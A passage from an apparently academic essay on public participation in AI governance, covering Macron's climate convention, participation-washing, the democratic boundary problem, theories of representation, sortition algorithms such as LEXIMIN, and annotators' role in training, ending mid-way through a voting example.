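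The promise came close to L2, except that Macron had set no rules for a veto in advance. In June 2020 he accepted 146 proposals and used what he called his "jokers" to reject three, including a 110 km/h speed limit on motorways and a 4 per cent tax on large dividends. Ministers and legislators then altered much of what he had accepted. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half.

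Estimates differ on how many of the convention's proposals the government adopted. The environmental news site Reporterre found in 2021 that the government had adopted about a tenth of them as written. The government's own figure was far higher because it included measures carried out in part. The convention's members met again in early 2021 and gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

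The French exercise failed by the standard of what its 150 participants had been promised, but it had much more influence than the AI exercises. Their recommendations changed a national law in dozens of places. Because their text was public and precise, French newspapers could report every departure from it, and each refusal hurt Macron politically. OpenAI's participants, by contrast, ranked sample answers and never endorsed a proposal, so the company had no text of theirs to depart from.

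### Why companies stop at consultation

For *Going Public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and outside experts about why participation at commercial AI laboratories so rarely comes with power. The interviewees generally thought participation would make AI more beneficial to society, but they described several obstacles. Participation takes a lot of money and staff time, and it is "atomised", meaning that individual teams try it without any company-wide practice. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the people they invited, and nobody had an incentive to be open about what they had done. It was also hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose model, which has no particular setting or group of users. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories.

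Atomisation may be the most important of these obstacles. A research team can organise a survey on its own budget, but it can't promise that the company will obey the result, because other departments control the product. In the 2025 OpenAI exercise, for example, the researchers who had gathered the public's views took their proposals through internal reviews, where colleagues weighed them against safety policy, limits on deployment and product changes already under way.

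Delgado and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, after analysing published projects and interviewing 12 AI researchers and practitioners. Most projects consulted people about a system whose purpose the developers had already settled, and few let participants decide whether to build it. Two sets of 12 interviews are too few to show how common this is. They also probably over-represent enthusiasts, since people with no interest in participation are unlikely to volunteer to discuss it. But this bias makes the main finding more believable, because even the enthusiasts could point to hardly any cases in which participants had decided something.

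Siu also points to competitive pressure and the speed of development, which make users' preferences a lower priority even in well-meaning companies. The companies also give substantive reasons for how they treat public input. OpenAI says that a panel sees only part of the problem and cannot know, for example, how reliably a model can infer a user's intentions. Meta says that it consults the public because agents involve difficult trade-offs with no simple answers, and because companies need to understand what people expect of them. This explains why a company would want to listen but gives it no reason to be bound by what it hears. Meta does not claim otherwise and calls the forum "public consultation".

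### Participation-washing

Critics suspect that such exercises mainly benefit the companies. Sloane and colleagues apply the term "participation-washing" to machine learning. It means using people's involvement to make a project look more democratic or caring than it is. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe the risk as co-optation, in which the ideal of empowering people masks private gain. They cite Birhane and colleagues, who compare it to how colonial rulers absorbed local authorities into their own administration, where their participation helped to legitimise foreign rule.

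The lack of much change is evidence for the charge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, likewise find that the choice of principles for AI systems is often opaque and lacks sufficient public input or scrutiny. Three years of experiments with several thousand people have led to one clause and a handful of clarifications, which is too little for the time those people gave.

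Small effects don't prove bad faith, however. Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations have to learn how to run these processes, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would compare a company with its rivals and its own past, not with an ideal. By that standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for taking even a single clause from the public, since most developers have not done so. Several organisers have also published material that their critics can use. OpenAI released its participants' answers as a public dataset and listed "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations of its study, which it would be unlikely to do if its aim were to look legitimate.

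The charge is fairest when organizers claim more for an exercise than it delivered. In announcing the agents forum, Stanford said that it put "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents", but didn't identify a decision. Meta's more modest account of the same event is accurate. The reply about learning also gets weaker with time. A first forum with no visible effect on any product may be practice, but by the third or fourth the company should be able to say in advance what it will do with the answers. Siu, whose laboratory runs the forums and would like to run more, has come to think that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants companies to make public input a regular part of product development and governments to give them a reason to do it.

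## Who has to be included?

Anthropic took a principle about accessibility from 1,002 Americans and applied it to Claude's users everywhere, although nobody outside the United States had helped write it. Few people will object to a chatbot that accommodates disabled users. But if 1,000 Americans wrote a rule about political persuasion for a chatbot used in a hundred countries, people in the other ninety-nine could fairly ask why it should apply to them.

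### A vote on who may vote

Suppose the company in the example tries to settle this by holding a vote on whether foreigners should have a say in its persuasion rule. It first has to decide who can vote. If only Americans can, 60 per cent might say no, which would confirm the choice to exclude foreigners. If all the chatbot's users can, 70 per cent might say yes, which would confirm the choice to include them.

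Political theorists call the question of who has to be included the *boundary problem*. Frederick Whelan, quoted in Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), concluded that it "cannot be decided democratically". Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that handing the question to another democratic body doesn't help, because somebody has to choose that body's members too. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a council to decide how much each group's input counts, but it would face the same difficulty.

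Some philosophers conclude that any choice of constituency is partly arbitrary. They may then recommend keeping existing units, such as states, or leaving every boundary open to challenge from the people outside it. Miller finds neither option satisfactory, because redrawing boundaries has sometimes improved democracy, but a democracy also needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions. Other philosophers have looked for a principle that would identify the right constituency without a vote.

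### Everyone a decision affects

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, find an early version in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and note that many people credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he saw that it might give people a claim to vote in other countries' elections. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American elections because the results affected their country so much.

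In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. Possible effects matter because the people a decision actually affects depend on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote.

*Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024) explains why giving distant people a vote sounds strange. People have usually voted with their neighbours because those were the people they were most certain to deal with, often and on many serious matters. Goodin argues that living nearby mattered only as a sign of those dealings, and that it has become a poor one. He allows that distant people may be owed a vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. His argument fits chatbots well, since a user in Lagos may talk to a model built in California more often than to their neighbours. *The Right to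 AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI directly, claiming that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to help govern them.

A decision can affect someone deeply without giving them a right to take part in it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, borrows an example from Robert Nozick: the suitors a person turns down have no vote on whom she marries. Miller points out that job candidates don't sit on the selection committee, however much they need the job. A strict rule on persuasion by a chatbot could likewise ruin political consultants who had planned to use it in campaigns, but that would be a perverse reason to give them a vote. Miller thinks affected people can usually demand only that decision-makers give their interests due consideration.

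He is right about the consultants. But a company that relies on this distinction has to show that it considered people's interests, and executives who have never asked a Nigerian about the persuasion rule will find that hard to show for Nigeria. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a "tripwire". If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out not to be a vote.

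### Everyone who has to obey

Abizadeh relies on a narrower principle, which covers only the people whom power coerces. He applies it to borders:

1. A democratic state owes a justification to everyone it coerces, and this means letting them take part in the decision, on terms that treat them as free and equal.
2. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with police dogs, detention and deportation.
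3. So a state owes foreigners, too, a part in deciding how it controls its borders.

Coercion matters to Abizadeh because it always subjects one person to another's will, even if the coerced person still has plenty of good options. He rejects the objection that a people has the right to govern itself, because it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is who "the people" are. Whoever draws a border exercises power over the people it shuts out, so he concludes that the democratic public is "in principle unbounded". Separate states can still be legitimate, but a state may control its borders alone only if its right to do so has been justified to outsiders as well.

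Philosophers disagree about how many people this *all-subjected principle* includes. Goodin notes that states often claim the right to prosecute terrorism by anyone, anywhere, which arguably makes most of humanity subject to their laws. Miller replies that a threat of prosecution most people will never hear of doesn't shape their lives, and that states should stop passing such sweeping laws rather than give the whole world a vote on them. Valentini doubts that coercing people requires giving them a vote, even when the coercion is direct. If a stranger tries to force his way into your flat, the police may stop him, although he had no say in your decision to keep him out.

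The principle gives the persuasion rule a small constituency. As with the shopping assistant, the company coerces at most the users who have no reasonable alternative, perhaps because their welfare office deals with the public only through this chatbot. Lazar's broader idea of governing would include all users, since the rule determines what can happen in their conversations, but not the neighbour who has never opened the app. The people most clearly subject to the rule may be the annotators who grade the model's replies during training. They have to apply the rule even if they disagree with it, and can lose their jobs if they refuse.

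### More say for people with more at stake

*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, so strong feelings alone don't give her more power. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Someone with no stake gets no vote, and a decision that concerns only one person, such as what she believes, is hers alone.

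They support this with a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a concave function, which can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If each voter chooses the option that serves her better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is larger than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). Each vote's weight equals the voter's own gain or loss, so the side with the greater total weight also has more to gain. Every option gets a single total, so the rule also avoids the cycles that can arise under ordinary majority voting, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

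Suppose 100 people choose between a loose persuasion rule and a strict one, and let f leave all the scores unchanged. Sixty casual users would each gain 1 from the livelier model that the loose rule allows. The other forty are prone to conspiracy theories and would each lose 3 under the loose rule. The loose rule wins by 60 to 40 with equal votes but loses by 120 to 60 with weighted votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they would prefer. Measuring the stakes is harder. They say the measure has to come from a theory of social justice, but people who disagree about persuasion often disagree about justice too. If a chatbot argues a teenager out of his religion, his devout mother may think it has gravely harmed him, while his secular uncle may think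 it has helped him. Whoever sets the weights before the vote has to side with one of them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want to weight votes, but they see serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and defend a rival one.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people with more at stake should have more power, but they don't insist on exact proportions. A company could roughly follow this by reserving more places on its panel for those people, though it would still need a fair way to fill them. It can't just tell them to leave if they are unhappy, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept exit as a substitute for a say only when the group is large and anonymous and the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complex way. A user who cancels her subscription doesn't tell the company whether the model argued too much or too little.

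### Who would decide the persuasion rule

The table applies the principles to an American company whose chatbot has users in a hundred countries. It counts people as affected only if the persuasion rule is likely to make a difference to them. Goodin's 2007 version counts possible effects, so it would include almost everyone alive.

| Group | All-affected | All-subjected | Proportional stake |
|---|---|---|---|
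| Users | In | In if they have no reasonable alternative | A moderate say, and more for those who depend on the chatbot |
| Non-users whom users influence | In | Out | A small or large say, depending on what the users' opinions can do to them |
| Annotators | In | In, because they must apply the rule at work | A small say |
| Workers the chatbot displaces, such as telephone fundraisers | In if the rule determines how much of their work it can do | Out | A large say if their jobs depend on the rule |
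| People living near data centres | Out, unless the rule makes people use the chatbot much more | Out | Little or none |
| Future people | In, but unable to vote | Out | A say that trustees exercise for them |

The principles differ most clearly over non-users. A refugee might live in a town where half the voters use the chatbot and the next election will decide whether she can stay. She isn't subject to the persuasion rule, so the all-subjected principle gives her no say in it. The all-affected principle, in its one-person-one-vote form, gives her the same say as a user who only asks for recipes. The proportional principle gives her much more.

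For some of the other groups, which decision is being made matters more than which principle is used. People who live beside a data centre have no special interest in how the chatbot argues, but they care a lot about whether the company doubles the size of the building. Annotators may care less about the wording of the rule than about how many disturbing replies they have to read in a day. Miller therefore argues that we cannot settle who decides separately from what they decide and where the decision applies. A panel that was ideal for deciding the persuasion rule could be the wrong one to approve a data centre.

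Future people are also hard to include, because they can't be invited to take part. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius treats this as a separate boundary problem and mentions representing them by proxy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give future people's share of power to trustees, and think the present electorate as a whole can fill that role. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö asks whether the all-affected principle can deal adequately with future generations at all. The question matters little for a persuasion rule that the company is likely to rewrite within two years, but it matters more for a decision about whether to publish the model for anyone to download, because the company could never recall the copies.

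### Why democracy is valued

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have asked who should have a say in the global governance of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024), they start from the premise that AI governance should be global and that good outcomes aren't enough to make it legitimate. It also has to meet at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties that legitimacy requires.

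*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) says that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. But Erman and Furendal think this doesn't settle who should have a say in which decisions, because that depends on why we value democracy and what reasons we have to extend it to AI. Their later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026), warns that control by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and calls for structures that let the people AI affects influence its regulation. They doubt that technology companies currently have the right kind of authority to democratise AI governance themselves.

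Who should help decide the persuasion rule can depend on why democracy is valuable. If it is valuable because nobody should rank above anyone else, as Kolodny holds, the constituency should include everyone over whom the company has power. That could include the refugee, if the company's influence on the voters who decide her future counts as power over her. If democracy is valuable because it protects people from coercion, the users who cannot leave have the strongest claim to be included. For an instrumentalist like Arneson, nobody has a claim to be included for her own sake. On his view, the company should ask whoever would improve the rule, which might mean inviting far more relatives of conspiracy theorists than a cross-section of its users would contain.

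Valentini goes further, arguing that no single principle can settle who should decide. She thinks democracy is a family of procedures that serve several values, such as equality, stability and basic rights, and that the best procedure varies with the circumstances. She tests this view on her reactions to two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She expected the American result to affect her more, but her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more. She explains this partly by noting that Britain could easily have included long-term EU residents, whereas the United States could not have let the whole world vote. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep her rights as an EU citizen, which the referendum put in doubt.

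One person's reactions are weak evidence, and Valentini admits that the second reason can be disputed, because any member state was free to leave. But she identifies a kind of claim that the other principles miss. Someone who has organized her work around a chatbot under one set of rules has a complaint about a sudden change that a new customer doesn't have, even if the change affects them both equally.

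### Panels drawn from one country or one company's customers

Every exercise described so far left out people with some claim to be included. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Facebook let only its users vote on its terms, although users' photographs must often have shown people who had never joined. France's climate convention came closer to meeting the all-subjected principle, since its members came from the population that would have to obey the law, but France's emissions also affect people elsewhere.

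A panel of customers will predictably favor customers' interests. If the chatbot's users enjoy a model that argues forcefully about politics, their votes will not reflect what this does to the refugee. Their approval is therefore a poor justification for a rule that also affects other people.

Miller suggests several ways to correct a mismatch between the people who decide and the people their decision reaches. The company could widen the constituency, although he warns that this may achieve little. If 30 Kenyans join a panel of 1,000, the other 970 can still outvote them. The company could instead narrow the area where the decision applies, so that an American panel writes the rule for the United States and a Kenyan panel writes one for Kenya. Jennifer Rubenstein's converse of the all-affected principle, as summarised by Fung and Gray, supports this option because it holds that people whom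 a decision doesn't affect should have no influence over it. Most Americans have little at stake in how a chatbot discusses a Kenyan county election.

One problem with national rules is that a majority might tell the model to promote its religion to everyone in the country. Some decisions also can't be divided by country. If a company releases one model worldwide, a national panel that approves the safety tests approves them for everyone. In that case, the company could take that decision off the panel's agenda and leave the panel with the decisions that concern only its own country.

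A partial panel is easier to defend when the company claims less for it. If twenty annotators report that nobody can apply the persuasion rule consistently to jokes in Swahili, the company has useful evidence whether or not they represent anyone. Similarly, DeepMind's STELA project could leave most people out because its researchers didn't need to present the results as the will of the public. Practical limits can also excuse leaving people out, as Valentini's comparison of the two votes implies. But this excuse gets weaker as companies learn to reach more people. OpenAI has recruited participants in 19 countries, so a company of similar size can hardly say that it could only ask Americans.

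The hardest case is a panel that includes only some groups but makes rules that bind others. By Abizadeh's reasoning, the people left out would need a real part in deciding whether the panel should have that power. People from many countries might agree, for example, that each country's citizens should decide how a chatbot discusses their own elections. Abizadeh wrote in 2008 that no global institutions existed in which states could justify their borders in this way, and a company can't create such an institution for AI by sending out a survey. The company can at least name the groups its panel leaves out, let them object before the rule takes effect, and set a date on which the rule expires unless a broader panel renews it.

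## When can a few people stand in for everyone?

Even if everyone agreed that the persuasion rule concerns all of the chatbot's users and the people those users influence, the company couldn't bring several hundred million people together for several weekends. A small group of 1,000 people would have to decide for them, and everyone else could ask what makes those people their representatives.

### Four ways to represent someone

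Hanna Pitkin gave the standard analysis in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that rival theories of representation had often each described one part of it. Four of those parts matter here. People may have *authorised* someone to act for them, as a client does by hiring a lawyer. A representative may be *answerable* to them, so that she has to account for what she did and can lose her position. She may *resemble* them, as John Adams wanted when he said an assembly should be a portrait of the people in miniature. Or she may *act for* them, by pursuing their interests and responding to their wishes.

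Someone can represent people in some of these senses but not others. If a senator wins an election and then spends six years serving an oil company, her voters authorised her and can remove her, but she didn't act for them. Pitkin doubted that resemblance could justify much power. Resemblance is useful when we want information about a population, but it concerns what representatives are like rather than what they do, and nobody can hold a person to account for being typical.

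This is a problem for the panel of 1,000. A well-run lottery can make the panel resemble its constituency more closely than any parliament does, but most users never authorised it, and its members face no consequences after the last weekend. Its defenders need either a better argument that resemblance is enough or another source of authorisation and accountability.

Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that an audience can accept, reject or ignore. The singer Bono once said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. In Saward's view, that was a real claim to represent them, and what matters is how they respond. If the company announces that "1,000 people like you" chose its persuasion rule, it makes a claim about the panel and also describes its users, perhaps as sensible people who dislike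 lectures. A user who answers "they don't speak for me" disputes both the claim and the description.

Saward explains how unelected people, such as the founders of a patients' group, can come to represent others. Audiences may accept a false claim to represent others, which then has only perceived legitimacy. Saward therefore gives most weight to whether the people the claim is about accept it over time, in conditions where they could realistically object. Few ChatGPT users know that about 1,000 people ranked answers for OpenAI in 2025, so the users' silence doesn't count as acceptance.

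### From 60,000 people to 110 seats

Sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery, sounds like drawing names from a hat. In practice it takes several steps, which DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide by a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, sets out roughly as follows:

1. The organisers send invitations to a random sample of the population, often 10,000 to 30,000 people.
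2. Those who are willing to serve reply and give details such as their age, gender and education. They form the *pool*.
3. The organisers set quotas so that the panel will match the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. A computer draws a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

The second step causes most of the problems, because typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people accept. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715, or 2.9 per cent, volunteered. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. The researchers estimated that the least willing kind of person in the pool had a 0.78 per cent chance of volunteering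 when invited.

If the organisers had drawn 110 names from the pool at random, each volunteer would have had a 6.4 per cent chance of a seat. An invited person of average willingness to volunteer would have had about a 1 in 545 chance of serving, and one of the least willing kind about 1 in 2,000. The draw would have treated every volunteer equally, but some kinds of people would have been just over a quarter as likely as average to serve.

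Flanigan and colleagues propose to cancel this out by favouring the volunteers who were least likely to come forward. If qᵢ is the probability that person i volunteers when invited, and the panel has k seats, then person i's chance of selection from the pool is

k(1/qᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ(1/qⱼ),

where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. In a pool like the British one, the sum should come to about 60,000, the number of people invited. A volunteer whose q was 0.78 per cent would then have a 23.5 per cent chance of selection, and one of average willingness about 6 per cent. Multiplying each chance by the probability of volunteering brings both people back to about 1 in 545.

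The method depends on estimating q from survey data. It cannot help with people who would never volunteer, and it cannot choose anyone who isn't in the pool. Only four volunteers for the British assembly said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although that group's share of the population entitled it to 6.5 seats. A panel on AI could easily have the same gap, since people who find the subject boring are unlikely to give up several weekends for it, even though the persuasion rule affects them too.

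### Evening out the volunteers' chances

Most organisers use quotas instead of estimating how willing each person was to volunteer. Quotas correct the panel's make-up but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose half the population went to university, but 80 of 100 volunteers did. If a panel of ten must include five graduates, each graduate who volunteered has a 6.25 per cent chance of selection and each of the other volunteers has a 25 per cent chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when the pool is skewed in this way.

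But chances can be much more unequal than the quotas require. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examines an algorithm it calls LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation in Britain had been using. LEGACY picked members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being on it. The researchers ran LEGACY 10,000 times on the pools of ten real assemblies and compared it with their own algorithm, LEXIMIN. The table shows four of the ten.

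| Volunteers | Seats | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | At most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | At most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the largest pool, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer no more than about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being selected, although it was possible to give every volunteer at least a 1 in 38 chance. The last pool is an exception because its quotas ruled out few panels.

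LEGACY disadvantaged people with many over-represented traits. Such people volunteer more often, but not by enough to make this fair. In the typical pool, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, people like her would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of people already volunteer.

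LEXIMIN first builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas and assigns each panel a probability. It chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Checking every possible panel would take far too long, so it starts with a few and keeps adding whichever one would most improve fairness, until no addition helps. It then draws one panel at random, using the assigned probabilities.

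The draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw three digits. Each volunteer could look up how many panels she was on and check everyone else's chances. This comes close to meeting Lazar's publicity requirement, at least for the last step of the selection.

Under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can claim to have them and may raise her chance of selection to 100 per cent, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out. A rival rule that limits the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, add that LEXIMIN draws from only a few panels, so some pairs of volunteers may almost always serve together and others never. Their alternative gives every panel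 that meets the quotas the same probability. It has the same effect as drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes, but it is much faster. The algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. But it makes individual chances less equal than LEXIMIN does, so organisers have to decide whether they care more about equal chances for individuals or equal chances for panels.

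No algorithm can correct for a trait that nobody recorded. The 2020 paper on self-selection observes that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee any young women. A panel on chatbots could match the census on age, sex and education and still include nobody who relies on a chatbot for company. People who are selected may still not be heard. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports that an EU-funded project found diverse assemblies often fail people who belong to several marginalised groups, partly because the usual ways of running a discussion silence them.

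### Lawmakers chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies usually advise policymakers, though *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* mentions that some theorists want them to replace legislatures. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving randomly chosen citizens a central role in making laws.

She argues that elections favour people who stand out through wealth, confidence or ambition, so most citizens can vote but have no real prospect of holding office. A lottery with frequent rotation gives everyone the same chance to rule. She also expects it to produce better laws, because people with different backgrounds notice different problems and make different mistakes, while a chamber full of lawyers tends to share blind spots. To the objection that nobody authorised these lawmakers, she replies that citizens could vote to set up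 the system, and that this vote would authorise every later panel without a vote on its members. Citizens outside the panel could put proposals on its agenda or force a referendum on its laws.

An equal chance of serving is worth less in a large constituency. If a chatbot has 300 million users and the company draws a new panel of 1,000 every year for fifty years, a user's chance of ever serving is about 1 in 6,000, which is very different from taking turns. Defenders who point out that an ordinary person has even less chance of becoming an executive at the company show only that the panel is less exclusive than the company's leadership.

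Cristina Lafont's objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) would apply even if the draw were perfect:

1. A random panel resembles the public when it first meets.
2. Its members then spend weeks hearing evidence, and many change their minds. That is the purpose of the exercise.
3. By the time they vote, their opinions therefore no longer mirror those of the public, which has heard none of the evidence.
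4. The members also usually disagree with each other at the end. Someone who wasn't there has no way of knowing whether she would have sided with the majority.
5. So a binding decision by the panel asks everyone else to defer *blindly*, to people whose reasoning they didn't share and whom they can't control.

Lafont accepts that voters often defer to politicians. But voters can choose a party whose general outlook they share, follow what it does and vote it out, so their deference isn't blind in the same way.

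A case from Canada illustrates her third step. In 2007, a citizens' assembly of 103 randomly chosen Ontarians, who had spent months studying electoral systems, voted 94 to 8 to recommend a new one. In the referendum that followed, 63 per cent of voters chose to keep the old one, so the assembly's vote was a poor guide to the wider public's. The assembly may still have been right, since many voters knew little about the proposal, but Lafont argues that being right would not have entitled it to impose the new system.

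Juries are only a partial precedent for deferring to a small group of strangers. A jury can send someone to prison after hearing evidence that the public never heard, but it decides one case under a law it didn't write. Deciding whether a chatbot may argue about politics with several hundred million people is closer to writing a law.

A more promising reply is to put the panel's proposal to a vote, as Ontario did and as Ireland did with abortion. An assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended liberalising the law, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. Voters had the final say, so nobody had to defer blindly, and the assembly's report gave them something to debate. This is close to the role Lafont wants for such panels. She would use their conclusions to challenge officials and public opinion, and to draw attention to questions the public has neglected. A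 company would probably struggle to copy the Irish model, given how few users took part in Facebook's votes.

Landemore's supporters have a better argument about companies than about states. Lafont compares lottery-chosen lawmakers with elected ones, whom voters can remove. Users cannot remove the executives who currently write the persuasion rule, and most have never heard of them, so users already defer blindly. If a company is going to write the rule anyway, having a well-chosen panel write it instead of executives reduces the executives' power without taking any control away from users. Lafont could answer that the panel would be an improvement but would still lack authority, and that users should have a representative they can control.

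### Whether everyone else accepts the result

The idea of assemblies is popular. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which an average of 77 per cent of respondents thought it important for governments to create assemblies. In a Sciences Po survey the following year, which covered Italy instead of the United States, between 55 and 71 per cent said governments should be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. But these questions didn't measure whether people would accept a particular decision, especially one they disliked.

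In an experiment reported in *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger asked almost 2,000 Germans to judge imaginary citizens' forums that differed in size, powers and results. Respondents were fairly reserved about the forums, and generally preferred those with close links to elected institutions to those that decided alone. They thought a forum more legitimate when they liked its recommendations. People disaffected with politics were keener to give forums real power.

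For *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a government made a decision. Political support was higher than after an ordinary decision by politicians when the government adopted all of a panel's recommendations, and lower when it adopted none. A company that convenes a panel and then overrules it may therefore have less public trust than one that never convened a panel.

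Both experiments used short descriptions of made-up cases, and people can easily accept a decision that doesn't affect their own lives. The results still give a company some practical guidance, such as that people who dislike a decision will want more than an assurance that the panel was random. They are weaker evidence about authority, because they measure perceived legitimacy. Lafont objects that people who weren't on the panel have no good reason to defer to it, and they might be quite willing to defer even without a good reason.

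### People paid to grade answers

AI companies already depend on small groups of people whose judgments affect every user. Developers pay annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind the annotators prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely their judgments matched those of its own researchers. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

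None of Pitkin's four grounds makes these contractors representatives of the public. OpenAI hired them, so the public had not authorised them and could not dismiss them. The company chose people who agreed with its researchers, which was a sensible way to get consistent data but made the group less likely to resemble the public. The contractors weren't acting for the public either, because their job was to apply OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

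The choice of annotators can have political effects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. Models trained with human feedback tended to give answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. The study doesn't establish whether the annotators, their instructions or something else in the training caused this.

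The best argument for listening to annotators is that they judge actual replies. An annotator may see the persuasion rule applied to fifty sarcastic remarks about vaccines in a morning, while the 620 panel members who voted for the rule may never have seen it applied to one. A company could recruit annotators by lottery and from many countries, which would improve the data, but they would still be following the company's instructions. To make them representatives, the company would have to let them decide what counts as a good answer, and they would then be a citizens' panel that judges actual replies.

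### Predicting what everyone would say

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one citizen, the "voter of the year", and works out from the answers who should govern the country. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story to ask what status such predictions should have now that language models can make some of them.

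Researchers have already built modest versions. One team trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people in collective decisions. In an experiment called Generative Social Choice, a model wrote statements about abortion policy based on what participants had told it, and 84 per cent of the participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A company could use similar methods to predict how each of its users would vote on the persuasion rule, including those who would never answer an invitation to join a panel.

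In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what would be missing even if the models' predictions were accurate. This is the right question, because an objection based on today's error rates will weaken as models improve.

The public may have no single verdict to predict. Suppose seven people rank three rules for the chatbot: never argue about politics, argue only when asked, and argue freely.

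| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never | When asked | Freely |
| 2 | When asked | Freely | Never |
| 1 | Freely | When asked | Never |

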